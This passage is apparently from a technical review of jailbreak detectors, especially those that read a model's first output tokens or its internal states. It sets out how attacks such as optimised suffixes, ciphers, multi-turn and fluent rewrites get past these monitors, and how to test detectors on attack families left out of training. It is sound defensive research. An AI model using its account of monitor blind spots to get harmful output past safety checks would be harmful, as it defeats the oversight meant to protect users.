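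The 10% figure is not a miss rate, because a detector that reads probabilities could tell a refusal from a jailbroken reply that starts with the same word. For example, a model might begin a refusal with "I" at a probability of 0.99 and a jailbroken reply with "I" at 0.45. A detector could also miss a jailbroken reply that starts with a different word, because the reply may look like an ordinary answer. The true share of matches may also be higher than 10%. Kumar and Ahuja noticed that the HarmBench classifier tends to rate some successful jailbreaks as harmless, and the count would leave out any it misjudged.

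### Harm that starts late

When a harmful reply begins with background information or a safe answer to another question, its first-token probabilities look like those of an ordinary answer. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Kelp* that harmful content from models with strong safety training can be brief and appear in the middle of a reply. Their monitor, also called Kelp, learns to score the first ten tokens of every reply as harmless, even when the reply later turns harmful, so it is a poor choice for first-token detection, even if it works well later in the reply.

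Responses that turn harmful late are a problem for any detector that waits for harmful text to appear, but a detector that predicts from the first tokens fails only when those tokens contain no sign of what follows.

Existing benchmarks rarely test detectors on replies that start safely and turn harmful later. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) notes that most unsafe replies turn harmful near the start. A classifier can therefore appear to work by reacting to the request or to a few early words. The report's benchmark, SingStreamBench, includes prompts with several questions, where the model gives some safe answers before the unsafe one. It also pairs harmful requests with safe refusals to catch classifiers that react only to the request.

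Monitors can rank differently on different benchmarks. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) compares its monitor, ToRA, with SingProbe and Qwen3Guard-Stream. At a 5% false-alarm rate on Qwen3Guard's test set, SingProbe detected 71.8% of unsafe replies, ToRA 83.6% and Qwen3Guard-Stream 84.7%. On SingStreamBench, SingProbe had the highest AUROC, at 0.986, against 0.928 for ToRA and 0.945 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The two comparisons use different measures, and each benchmark may favour the monitor whose developers built it. A test that records where the harm begins in each reply would be more informative, because it could show whether most of the missed replies turn harmful late.

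Some monitors raise an alarm before any harm appears. For *NExT-Guard*, annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 replies, and both Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM tended to stop the replies before that token. The paper attributes this to overreaction to keywords, but the monitors may instead have predicted the harm correctly, which is what an early detector should do. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations because it used only replies with unsafe passages, and so did not test whether the monitors let harmless replies continue.

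### Encoded meaning

Word lists are of little use when the model replies in a cipher or an unfamiliar language. A detector that reads probabilities can still run, but the model may be uncertain about the next token only because the format is unusual. These detectors are therefore likely to miss attacks, raise false alarms on harmless coded text, or both. A judge that cannot decode the reply would record a successful attack as a failure, which would hide the problem. These are inferences from how the detectors work.

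Some attacks break harmful content into fragments so that the prompt looks harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that these attacks often become detectable once the model begins to reply, because the reassembled fragments resemble ciphers that Anthropic's input classifiers learned to block. The paper also suggests that a classifier that reads the prompt and reply together is harder to evade with disguised output. Neither point implies that the evidence appears within the first five or ten tokens.

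### Requests spread over several turns

In a multi-turn attack, the final reply can begin like an ordinary answer. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that TLO's five-token rule had no effect on such attacks.

In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) paired attack conversations with harmless ones on the same topics to measure how well attacks can be detected from single turns. A model that read each turn separately had an AUROC of 0.517, close to chance. A model that read the turns in sequence reached 0.908, but shuffling the turns reduced this to 0.633, so their order provided much of the evidence. Both models used the protected model's hidden states, so a detector with access only to the first output tokens is unlikely to do better from one turn.

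This failure can appear in test results as late alarms. A monitor that judges each turn separately may flag the conversation only after the model has given a harmful reply.

### Why fluent prompts can look ordinary

SPD (Single Pass Detection), Candogan and colleagues' detector, is a classifier that reads the probabilities of the most likely tokens at the first few positions of a reply. It does worse on some fluent attacks even though its training data includes them. The table shows its results on Vicuna 13B, an older open chat model. It also wrongly flagged about 12% of benign prompts on that model.

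| Attack | Fluent | Optimises for an affirmative opening | Test prompts | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | No | Yes | 300 | 99.0% |
| AutoDAN | Yes | Yes | 400 | 95.8% |
| PAP | Yes | No | 25 | 84.0% |
| PAIR | Yes | No | 150 | 79.3% |

The PAP figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 65% to 94%, and SPD was trained on only five PAP prompts. On GPT-4o mini, where SPD could use only the five most likely tokens at each position, it detected 96.3% of GCG prompts and 71.0% of PAIR prompts.

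Fluency alone doesn't explain these results, because AutoDAN is fluent and SPD still caught nearly all of it. What GCG and AutoDAN have in common is that they optimise for an affirmative opening. Candogan and colleagues explain why this might leave a trace by looking at the GCG loss for a single target token. Its derivative with respect to the logit of token j is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_j} = \begin{cases} p_j - 1 & \text{if } j \text{ is the target} \\ p_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

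Reducing the loss therefore means raising the target token's logit and lowering all the others, especially those of the most probable tokens. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.01 and "I" has 0.90, the derivatives of the loss with respect to their logits are −0.99 and +0.90, so lowering the logit of "I" reduces the loss nearly as much as raising that of "Sure" by the same small amount. The attacker can change the logits only through the prompt, and Candogan and colleagues offer this argument as an intuition, not a proof.

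Their measurements are consistent with a conflict between the two openings. Benign prompts usually had one or two likely first tokens, while attack prompts had more. SPD does not seem to detect attacks by the word "Sure". When the researchers instructed Vicuna to begin its answers to benign questions with "Sure, here is", 96.5% of the answers did so, and SPD's false-alarm rate fell from 11.8% to 0.5%.

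PAIR and PAP put no such direct pressure on the opening, so the model is freer to begin in a way that suits the request. If the prompt makes the request seem ordinary, a refusal may be unlikely, and the first-token distribution may resemble that of an ordinary answer. The detection rates and the difference in the number of likely tokens are measured, but this explanation is inferred. Four attacks on one model are too few to separate the effect of the optimisation target from other differences between the attacks.

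A case study by Kumar and Ahuja gives limited support to the idea that a fluent prompt can make a harmful request seem ordinary. They restored Llama's refusal of one AutoDAN prompt by strengthening an internal feature associated with harmful requests and weakening one associated with requests for computer code. They conclude that the prompt had made the request resemble a harmless coding question, but this is a single example and their interpretation of the features may be wrong.

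### Fixed and adaptive tests

The SPD results above come from fixed tests, whose prompts were created without regard to the detector. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the detector works and changes the attack to get past it, while still trying to obtain a harmful reply. Fixed tests measure how well a detector handles existing attacks, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform once attackers had a reason to avoid it.

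Candogan and colleagues ran a small adaptive test of SPD on Llama 2. No attack succeeded within 500 steps with either of two random seeds, while the ordinary version usually succeeded within 20 to 300. They suggest that it may be very hard, or even impossible, to force a harmful reply while keeping the model's output probabilities close to those of benign replies.

The result shows that this adaptation made the attack harder on Llama 2, but not that SPD is secure. The attack did not target the trained classifier itself, which may accept outputs quite unlike typical benign ones. SPD also worked better on Llama 2 than on any other model tested. On Vicuna, it missed about a fifth of PAIR prompts that were not designed to evade it.

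In general, a successful adaptive attack proves that a detector has a weakness, but a failed one shows only that one method did not find a weakness with the effort allowed. Even if all 100 of 100 independent attempts failed, the same method could still have a success rate of up to about 3%, and the success rates of other methods would remain unknown.

### Reading for longer

The simplest way to handle these attacks is to wait for more tokens before deciding, but this does not always help. On Vicuna, Candogan and colleagues found that reading more than about five positions did not necessarily improve SPD, as long as it kept enough candidate tokens at each position. Waiting is more useful when the harm begins late, but users may see harmful text before the detector decides.

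Suppose a service produces 100 harmful replies of 400 tokens each. In 60 of them the harm begins at token 6, in 30 at token 40, and in 10 at token 150. Every later token counts as harmful. The detector checks each reply once, and it stops 90% of the replies in which harm has already begun and 30% of the others.

| Check after | Replies stopped | Harmful tokens seen per reply, text shown immediately | Harmful tokens seen per reply, text held until the check | Initial wait if text is held |
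|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 30 | 259 | 259 | 0.1 seconds |
| 50 tokens | 84 | 79 | 52 | 1 second |
| 200 tokens | 90 | 190 | 37 | 4 seconds |

The averages include the replies that the detector misses, and the waiting times assume 50 tokens per second. If the service shows text immediately, users see the smallest amount of harmful text when the check happens at 50 tokens. Checking at 200 tokens stops six more replies, but by then users have seen much of the harmful text. If the service holds the text back, later checks always reduce exposure in this example, but every user has to wait, including those with harmless requests.

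The rates here are invented, and the number of tokens is only a rough measure of harm, because one short passage can contain everything an attacker needs.

### Rescoring throughout the reply

Scoring the reply repeatedly avoids having to choose a single moment for the check. In the test on 813 unsafe replies from Qwen3Guard's test set, *Run One, Get Two* reports these median detection delays:

| Monitor | Delay at 5% false alarms | Delay at 1% false alarms |
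|---|---|---|
| ToRA | 5 tokens | 8.3 tokens |
| SingProbe | 7 tokens | 12 tokens |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 7 tokens | 17 tokens |

For a service with 10,000 harmless replies, lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would reduce the number wrongly stopped from 500 to 100. ToRA's median detection delay would increase by about three tokens, and it might miss more attacks. The service could cover the median delay by holding back the latest nine tokens, which would take less than 0.2 seconds at 50 tokens per second, but some harmful text would still be visible in the slower half of detections. Part of ToRA's advantage over Qwen3Guard-Stream may come from the stopping rule, since ToRA requires only one high score and Qwen3Guard-Stream requires two in a row.

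Training labels also affect the delay. In a small pilot, a version of ToRA trained without labels for where the harm begins detected about as many unsafe replies as the full version (85.0% at a 5% false-alarm rate), but it detected them later, with a median delay of 25 tokens.

*SentGuard* (2026) checks a reply after each sentence instead of each token. The paper reports that, on average over five benchmarks, the detector caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within their first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. Two sentences can be much longer than ten tokens, so many of these alarms would come too late for first-token detection.

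Rescoring is still done without the text that comes next. *FreoStream* (2026) reports that this causes monitors to block sensitive but harmless replies and makes them less reliable against jailbreaks. To reduce these errors, Kelp keeps a running summary of earlier evidence. Learned gates update the summary quickly when new evidence is strong and slowly when it is weak, so a brief harmful passage can still count after the reply returns to harmless text. Li, Wu and colleagues report that this adds less than 0.5 milliseconds per token.

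### Accumulating evidence over turns

For multi-turn attacks, the summary has to carry over from one reply to the next. SafeDream does this with the hidden states of the protected model, which it reads just before each reply. A small network reduces these states to 69 numbers, and a classifier turns the numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1. SafeDream then adds up the evidence with CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method from 1954 for detecting gradual changes:

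$$G_t = \max\left(0,\; G_{t-1} + \log\frac{r_t}{1-r_t} - \kappa\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the risk score at turn t, $G_t$ is the running total, which starts at zero, and κ is the average log-odds, $\log(r/(1-r))$, in benign conversations. SafeDream raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold A. For example, with κ = −2 and A = 4:

| Turn | Risk score | Log-odds | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
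| 1 | 0.12 | −1.99 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −1.10 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.35 | −0.62 | 2.29 |
| 4 | 0.45 | −0.20 | 4.09 |

The total crosses the threshold at turn 4, but a rule that flags any single score above 0.5 would not have raised an alarm. In an ordinary conversation, the scores would stay near the benign average and the total would stay near zero.

When the running total is high but below the threshold, SafeDream also simulates how the conversation might continue. It predicts the next three turns eight times using messages from known attacks and eight times using harmless messages. If the total rises much further in the attack simulations, SafeDream raises the alarm early. In the example, this could happen at turn 3.

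Yan and colleagues tested SafeDream on three sets of multi-turn attacks. They measured its lead, the number of turns between the first alarm and the first reply that at least two of three safety classifiers rated harmful.

| Benchmark | AUROC | False alarms | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 0.908 | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| SafeDialBench | 0.912 | 6.6% | 1.20 turns |
| SafeMTData | 0.915 | 8.0% | 1.06 turns |

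Five monitors that judged each turn separately raised the alarm too late on average, with mean leads between −0.89 and −0.07 turns. Removing SafeDream's simulations cut its lead on XGuard-Train from 1.11 to 0.53 turns. Removing CUSUM instead increased the lead to 1.49 turns, but raised false alarms from 7.9% to 13.8%.

SafeDream's lead depends on how a harmful reply is defined. If one of the three classifiers is enough to label a reply harmful, the alarm on XGuard-Train comes an average of 1.53 turns after the first harmful reply. If all three must agree, it comes an average of 1.54 turns before. SafeDream outperformed the compared methods under every definition, but it warns more than a turn in advance only under definitions that count fewer replies as harmful. Its false-alarm rate of 7% or 8% would also interrupt many ordinary conversations.

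All the experiments used one protected model, Qwen2.5-7B, and SafeDream needs access to the protected model's hidden states. The data that SafeDream used to learn how attacks develop came from the same collections as the test conversations. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that it may need retraining to detect unseen attack families.

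## Designing a test on unseen attack families

Attackers keep finding new ways to build jailbreaks, so a detector in use will face attack families that its developer had no examples of. In a held-out family test, the developer simulates this by excluding one family from training, tuning and threshold setting, then measuring how many of that family's attacks the detector catches. Splitting the prompts at random does not test this, because it leaves attacks similar to the test attacks in the training data.

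### What a random split leaks

Suppose a developer turns each of 100 base requests into a jailbreak in four ways: with an optimised suffix, a rewriting model, one of five role-play templates, and a cipher. A random split puts 320 of the 400 attacks in the training set and 80 in the test set.

A test prompt might place request 17 in template 3. The developer used that template for 20 requests, so about 15 of the other 19 prompts are in the training set, and they match the test prompt word for word except for the request. Request 17 also appears in three other attacks, and there is about a 99% chance that at least one of those is in the training set. A detector could score well by memorizing the template, the topic or both.

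*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a typical jailbreak as a template plus a harmful request that attackers can swap for another, so prompts gathered from real users will also include many near-copies.

In other areas of security, detectors have scored lower when the test data was less like the training data. In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026), splitting the data by row left near-copies of 45.8% of the test rows in the training set. Holding out whole files removed most of these copies and lowered the same model's macro F1 by 0.31. Retuning the model recovered only about 0.01, so poor tuning does not explain the drop. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026) reports that accuracy on network intrusions fell by 0.19 to 0.23 when the attack types were new.

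The evidence most relevant to jailbreak detection comes from *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which used 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts. Ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the prompts at random, gave an AUROC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher (on a 100-point scale) than leaving out one whole dataset at a time.

### Splitting by family and by base request

The developer first sorts the attacks into families by how the attacker builds the prompt, because names can mislead. TAP is a close variant of PAIR, so a training set of PAIR prompts already covers much of what TAP does. A dataset collected from online forums may contain several families under one name.

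Each family then goes entirely into training or entirely into the test set, along with its failed attacks. In the example, holding out ciphers leaves 300 attacks for training. But the requests behind the cipher attacks are all still in the training data in other forms. This is a particular problem when the detector predicts whether an attack succeeds. If the model tends to answer requests about lock-picking and refuse requests about explosives, the detector can learn which topics get answers and use that to predict the outcome of a cipher attack, without having learned anything that applies to ciphers.

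The solution is to hold out some base requests too. With 20 of the 100 held out, the 400 attacks fall into four groups:

| | 80 training requests | 20 new requests |
|---|---|---|
| Three training families | 240 attacks, for training and tuning | 60 attacks, new request only |
| Held-out family | 80 attacks, new family only | 20 attacks, both new |

*The Model's Tell* (2026) uses a similar four-way division to test detectors of context leakage, in which an attacker gets a model to reveal its hidden instructions or retrieved documents. Its division uses the protected content in place of the base request.

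Comparing the groups helps explain a failure. If the detection rate is 93% on new requests, 60% on the new family and 58% on both, the new family is the main problem. This comparison works only if all four families use the same pool of requests. If the cipher attacks came from one benchmark and the others from another, a low detection rate on ciphers might be due to the requests rather than the cipher.

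### Matching the benign prompts

A detector can also pass a test by learning to tell the attack dataset from the benign one. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes reading a model's hidden states had learned instruction patterns and trigger words instead of harmful meaning, and that simple methods based on short word sequences performed comparably. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a classifier trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from reached 96.6%.

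The developer should therefore write harmless requests in every attack format and make them about as long as the attacks. In the example, these would be harmless questions with suffixes, in role-play templates and in ciphers. A test with only plain questions would miss false alarms like those TLO's early-stop rule raised on harmless requests in attack formats.

The benign set also needs harmless questions that sound harmful. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) calls these pseudo-malicious prompts and gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods in order to watch for them.

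Harmless prompts in the held-out format must stay out of training too. If the training data contained harmless cipher prompts but no cipher attacks, the detector could learn that ciphers are safe, and the test would then underestimate how well the detector handles a new format.

### Fixing the threshold and rotating the families

The developer should set the threshold using benign prompts that are in neither the training set nor the test set. For a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score that a fraction α of these prompts exceed. With 1,000 benign prompts and a target of 1%, it lies between the tenth and eleventh highest scores. This step uses no attacks, so the held-out family cannot influence the threshold.

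The same rule applies to every other choice, including the number of tokens n, the number of candidates m and the random seed. A developer who tries 20 settings and keeps the one that catches the most cipher attacks has tuned the detector on cipher attacks, even if the training data contained none.

The developer then repeats the whole procedure with a different family held out, retraining and setting a new threshold each time. If the developer also holds out each of five groups of 20 base requests in turn, there are 4 × 5 = 20 runs. Each of the 400 attacks is then tested once, by a detector whose training and threshold-setting data included neither its family nor its base request. The 20 runs take little compute for a small classifier that uses first-token probabilities, but a lot for a monitor with 8 billion parameters.

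Rotation can still leak information if the developer sees the results, changes the detector and runs the tests again. After a few rounds, every family has influenced the design. It is safer to set one more family aside and test on it only once, at the end.

### What each kind of test supports

Papers use "generalisation" for several different things:

| What is new in the test | Example | What a pass supports |
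|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | A random split of one collection | The detector works on more data of the same kind |
| Base requests | A known template with a new request | The detector does not depend on the topics it saw in training |
| An attack within a known family | Training on PAIR, testing on TAP | The detector can handle variations on a known procedure |
| An attack family | Training without ciphers, testing on ciphers | What the detector learned extends to at least one other procedure |
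| The target model | Training on Llama output, testing on Qwen | The detector may work on another model without retraining |
| Benign traffic | Setting the threshold on written instructions, testing on real conversations | The false-alarm rate may hold for real users |

A detector that passes one of these tests may still fail another. For example, it might recognise new families on one model but fail on another because that model begins its refusals differently. Tests that change several things at once, such as leaving out a whole dataset, are demanding, but they don't show which change caused a failure.

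### Twelve sets of attacks in *Beyond AUROC*

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on new attacks and new benign traffic together. Its four main detectors all use a model's internals. MTK (manifold trajectory kinetics) looks at how known benign and malicious prompts are arranged around a new prompt at each layer of the model, and flags unusual patterns. GradSafe compares gradients, HiddenDetect uses hidden states related to refusal, and the fourth is a linear probe. The baseline was a perplexity filter. None of these detectors uses the first output tokens, so their detection rates do not apply to detectors like SPD, but the problems the test exposed could affect any detector with a threshold.

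The attacks come from 12 sets, which the researchers call families. They include GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, translation into Zulu, and SAA, which combines a fixed template with an optimised suffix. Three of the sets are PAP prompts written by different models, so there are fewer than 12 families if attacks are classified by how the prompts are built. The researchers trained the probe on ordinary instructions and plain harmful requests, without any of the jailbreak sets. The target models were Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

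The first finding is that a threshold set on one dataset can produce more false alarms on another. The researchers set the threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of written instructions. On ToxicChat, which contains real users' prompts, MTK's false-alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%.

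A sample of 200 prompts gives a rough threshold, but chance could explain a false-alarm rate of only up to about 9%. Thresholds based on equally small samples of ToxicChat also led to fewer false alarms, so the main problem was the type of prompt. Setting the threshold on ToxicChat largely fixed the false alarms, but it also lowered the average detection rate over the 12 sets:

| Detector and model | False alarms, Dolly threshold | Detected, Dolly threshold | False alarms, ToxicChat threshold | Detected, ToxicChat threshold |
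|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, Llama 2 | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| MTK, Llama 3 | 11.6% | 93.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |
| Probe, Llama 2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| Probe, Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 2.8% | 50.6% |

All the false-alarm rates in the table are for ToxicChat. At a false-alarm rate close to the intended 5%, MTK misses more than two in five attacks on Llama 2. Someone who read only the detection rate with the Dolly threshold would think that it catches nearly all of them.

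### The sets behind the average

The average detection rate also conceals large differences between attacks. These are MTK's results with the threshold set on ToxicChat for 5% false alarms:

| Model | Mean AUROC | Mean detection rate | Worst set | AUROC on worst set | Detection rate on worst set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.935 | 57.0% | Zulu | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.962 | 74.2% | SAA | 0.918 | 0.2% |
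| Mistral | 0.943 | 60.8% | AutoDAN | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| Vicuna | 0.912 | 55.4% | SAA | 0.850 | 2.6% |

A detector can have an AUROC above 0.9 on a set of attacks and still miss almost all of them. On Llama 2, SAA prompts had an AUROC of 0.942, so they outscored 94.2% of benign prompts on average, but they had to outscore about 95% to trigger an alarm, and most fell just short. Letting the false-alarm rate rise from 5.4% to 7.6% increased the detection rate for SAA from 11.4% to 100%. The failure on Llama 3 was less sensitive to small changes in the threshold.

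Other detectors besides MTK also had this problem. In 11 of the 16 combinations of a main detector and a model, at least one attack set of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20%. With a target of 1% false alarms, no main detector had an average detection rate above 41.6%. The worst attack for one detector can evidently be easy for another. The perplexity filter caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, even at the 1% target, though its average detection rate over all 12 sets was only 12% to 17% on those models.

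### One base request repeated 500 times

Tehabsim and colleagues noticed that all the prompts in the released SAA set contained the same base request and differed mainly in their suffixes. The 500 test prompts therefore could not show whether MTK missed SAA attacks in general or only attacks with this request.

To find out, they built SAA-850, which puts 850 distinct requests into the SAA templates with the released suffixes. They also tested the same prompts without the suffixes.

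| Prompts | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released SAA, one request | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| SAA-850 with suffixes | 11.2% | 0.7% | 99.9% | 1.8% |
| SAA-850 without suffixes | 93.5% | 96.9% | 99.5% | 6.7% |

The detection rates barely changed with 850 requests, so the misses were not due to using a single request. The suffix caused the misses on the two Llama models, where removing it raised the detection rate to more than 90%. On Vicuna, MTK missed most of the prompts even without the suffix. The original result was right, although data from a single request could not have established it.

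Some of the 850 requests may appear in plain form among MTK's reference prompts, since both sets draw on AdvBench. That overlap should make detection easier, so it probably doesn't explain the misses.

SAA-850 shows how MTK handles these prompts, not whether it stops successful jailbreaks. The researchers reused the suffixes without optimising them for the new requests, so an unknown number of the attacks may fail. Of 40 replies they checked that the HarmBench classifier had labelled harmful, only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm. They therefore describe their detection rates as rates for attack prompts.

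### When the reference data changes

MTK compares each new prompt with a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew this bank at random and kept the test prompts fixed, the detection rate for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%, so the 100% in the table above is partly luck. The median detection rate was 30.3% over 50 random seeds, though other parts of the setup also varied between those runs.

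The seeds in MTK's released configuration ranked first of 50 by average AUROC on three models and second on the fourth. The researchers draw no conclusion about how MTK's developers chose the seeds, but the ranking is a good reason to report results for several seeds.

They also tested adding a missed attack to the reference data. Replacing 200 malicious references with SAA-style prompts raised the detection rate for SAA on Llama 3 from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other 11 sets fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered the detection rate for SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. Replacing the references with ordinary harmful prompts had little effect on the detection rate for SAA on Llama 3. A developer who adds examples of a new family therefore needs to test the old families again, and can no longer count the added one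 as unseen.

### Random and held-out splits on the same data

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, tested detectors on one dataset both with five random folds and by holding out each of seven attack families in turn. The dataset contains 4,047 sessions in which a language model used tools such as a web browser or a file reader, some of them under attack. The detectors read application records (such as the conversation and tool descriptions), the operating system's record of what the tools did, or both.

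| Detector | Evidence | AUROC, random split | AUROC, held-out families |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Both | 0.988 | 0.850 |
| AdaBoost | Both | 0.975 | 0.840 |
| TabPFN | Application records | 0.933 | 0.633 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 0.984 | 0.791 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | System records | 0.977 | 0.922 |

The random split overestimated every detector's performance, and for Llama it would have led a developer to choose the worse design. Using both kinds of evidence did slightly better on the random split, but using system records alone did far better on new attack families.

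Some of the drop may come from less familiar benign data rather than new attacks, because the researchers also removed benign sessions from the same hosts (the tools or servers involved in the attacks) in the held-out test. This is a sensible way to make the test stricter, but it changes both the attacks and the benign data at once. The families range from 35 to 508 successful attacks, and each counts equally towards the average.

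The researchers counted most attacks that had no recorded effect as negatives. A test of jailbreak success should likewise count failed jailbreaks as negatives. In most of these sessions, the model never used the compromised tool, so they are easier negatives than sessions in which an attack runs and fails. The researchers excluded 396 ambiguous sessions in which the model did use the tool. When they counted these as successful attacks instead, the trained detectors' AUROC changed by at most 0.045.

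A separate test used new agent software and a new language model but familiar attack families. TabPFN, using both kinds of evidence, scored 0.874 on held-out families but 0.662 on the new agent. King and colleagues traced the drop to one feature, a count of temporary files, because the original agent always created some whereas the new one often created none. The score on the new agent has a large standard error of 0.172, but the explanation is specific enough to be a useful warning. A detector that reads first tokens could likewise depend on patterns particular to its target model.

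### An unseen family with a familiar trace

A held-out test can also be too easy. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions, by holding out each of four attack families in turn. AdvGuard detected 99.90% of the attacks in one family and 100% in the other three, with no false alarms.

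The result may reflect what the four families have in common more than AdvGuard's ability to handle new ones. AdvGuard links similar queries within a session, and its final classifier receives only the strength and arrangement of these links. All four attacks send many related queries. A family with unfamiliar wording and a different search method still produces links like those the classifier was trained on if its queries are as repetitive as those of the other families.

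Other results in the paper support this interpretation. Together, the first-stage check of each query and a simple filter for sessions with unusually many similar queries reached 100% recall on three sets of conversations, before the final classifier was applied. The classifier mainly reduced false alarms. AdvGuard's false-alarm rate reached 3.4% in tests with other benign data, so its perfect score in the held-out test also depends on which benign queries that test used.

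Jailbreak families can share traces too. Several optimisation-based attacks use "Sure, here is" as their target opening, and a detector that has learned the effect of this target from GCG may recognise it in a family it has never seen. This is useful if future attackers keep the same target, but it is weak evidence that the detector will work on attacks with no target opening. The families in a test may also share a list of base requests, a target model or a source of benign prompts.

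Developers can check for such traces by running very simple detectors on the same split, each using only a feature such as prompt length, the probability of the top first token, or a count of common words. If one of these nearly matches the full detector on the held-out family, the test is probably too easy. King and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with an existing set of security rules, which had an AUROC of only 0.572 on held-out families, so those rules alone were not enough to pass their test.

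### What to report

A useful report gives the detection rate for each held-out family at a false-alarm rate chosen in advance, along with the false-alarm rate that the test actually produced. How many alarms would be false in service also depends on how rare attacks are there. The invented results below are for the four-family example, with a threshold set for 1% false alarms on benign prompts:

| Held-out family | Successful attacks detected | 95% interval | Failed attacks flagged |
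|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | 96 of 100 | 90% to 99% | 30% |
| Rewriting model | 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | 25% |
| Role-play templates | 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% | 88% |
| Ciphers | 10 of 25 | 21% to 61% | 35% |

The detection rate is 85% when all the attacks are pooled and 77% when the rates for the four families are averaged. The pooled rate is higher because few of the attacks are ciphers. Neither figure shows that the detector misses most cipher attacks, so the worst family's detection rate should be reported alongside the mean.

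The last column tests whether the detector predicts success. The detector flags 90% of the successful template attacks, but also 88% of the failed ones, so it is probably recognising the templates. For suffix attacks, it flags 96% of the successful ones and 30% of the failed ones, which is good evidence that its score is related to the outcome. The report should also name the judge, give an AUROC for successful against failed attacks within each family, and include human labels for a sample of replies.

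### How many prompts are enough

A perfect result on a small family is weak evidence. Suppose a detector catches all 25 successful attacks in a test. If its true miss rate is q and the attacks are independent, the probability of seeing no misses is $(1-q)^{25}$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the miss rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-q)^{25} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/25} \approx 0.11$$

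A detector that misses 11% of such attacks would still get a perfect score in one test out of 20. Ruling out a miss rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 attacks without a miss, and ruling out one above 1% takes 299. Published tests often use small families. The test of SPD on Vicuna had 25 PAP prompts, and each PAP set in *Beyond AUROC* had 19 to 44.

The bootstrap, a common way to compute intervals, draws new samples from the test results with replacement and measures how much the detection rate varies. If all 25 results are detections, every new sample also has a 100% detection rate, so the interval has zero width. The formula above avoids this problem.

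Both methods can also be too optimistic when prompts share a template or a base request. A detector that misses one prompt will probably miss others like it, so 100 attacks built from 20 requests contain less information than 100 unrelated ones. King and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole groups of related sessions instead of single sessions. For jailbreaks, the groups could be base requests, or templates if those affect the results more. The released SAA set is the extreme case. All 500 of its prompts share one request, so it can't be used to measure how results vary between requests.

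None of these intervals covers attack families that are missing from the test, and Tehabsim and colleagues acknowledge this about their own. The number of families usually limits what the test can show more than the number of examples does. If a detector passes on all four held-out families, and these are a random sample of the families it will face, the same formula with 4 in place of 25 still allows it to fail on up to 53% of families. If it passes on all 12 of 12 families, the limit is 22%. Future attackers will not choose their methods at random, and some will look for methods the detector misses.

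## Detection results on unseen attack families

Very few tests measure how well a detector that reads the first output tokens handles an attack family absent from its training data. The most detailed results are for SPD, which classifies the probabilities of the first tokens. Researchers have run similar tests on detectors that read the prompt or the model's internal state, and the results range from almost perfect detection to accuracy below that of always guessing the same label.

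### SPD's results across attacks

Candogan and colleagues trained versions of SPD for Vicuna 13B, each on a different set of attacks, and tested every version on five attacks. Each row below gives one version's training attacks and its detection rate on each test attack.

| Trained on | GCG | Adaptive attack | AutoDAN | PAIR | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.00% | 70.88% | 0% | 5.33% | 36.00% |
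| AutoDAN | 0% | 0% | 98.50% | 0% | 2.53% |
| PAIR | 34.00% | 46.20% | 13.25% | 82.67% | 84.00% |
| GCG and AutoDAN | 97.67% | 63.29% | 95.75% | 13.33% | 44.00% |
| GCG and PAIR | 99.00% | 92.41% | 2.25% | 70.67% | 68.00% |

The "adaptive attack" adapts its prompt to the target model, not to the detector. It is probably the attack Tehabsim and colleagues call SAA, which adds an optimised suffix to a fixed template.

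The 2.53% detection rate reported for PAP after training on AutoDAN must be wrong, because the PAP test set has 25 prompts and any rate on it must be a multiple of 4%. The figure would fit the adaptive attack, whose other rates are consistent with a set of about 158 prompts, so the paper may have swapped the two cells. Either way, when trained only on AutoDAN, SPD detects almost no other attacks.

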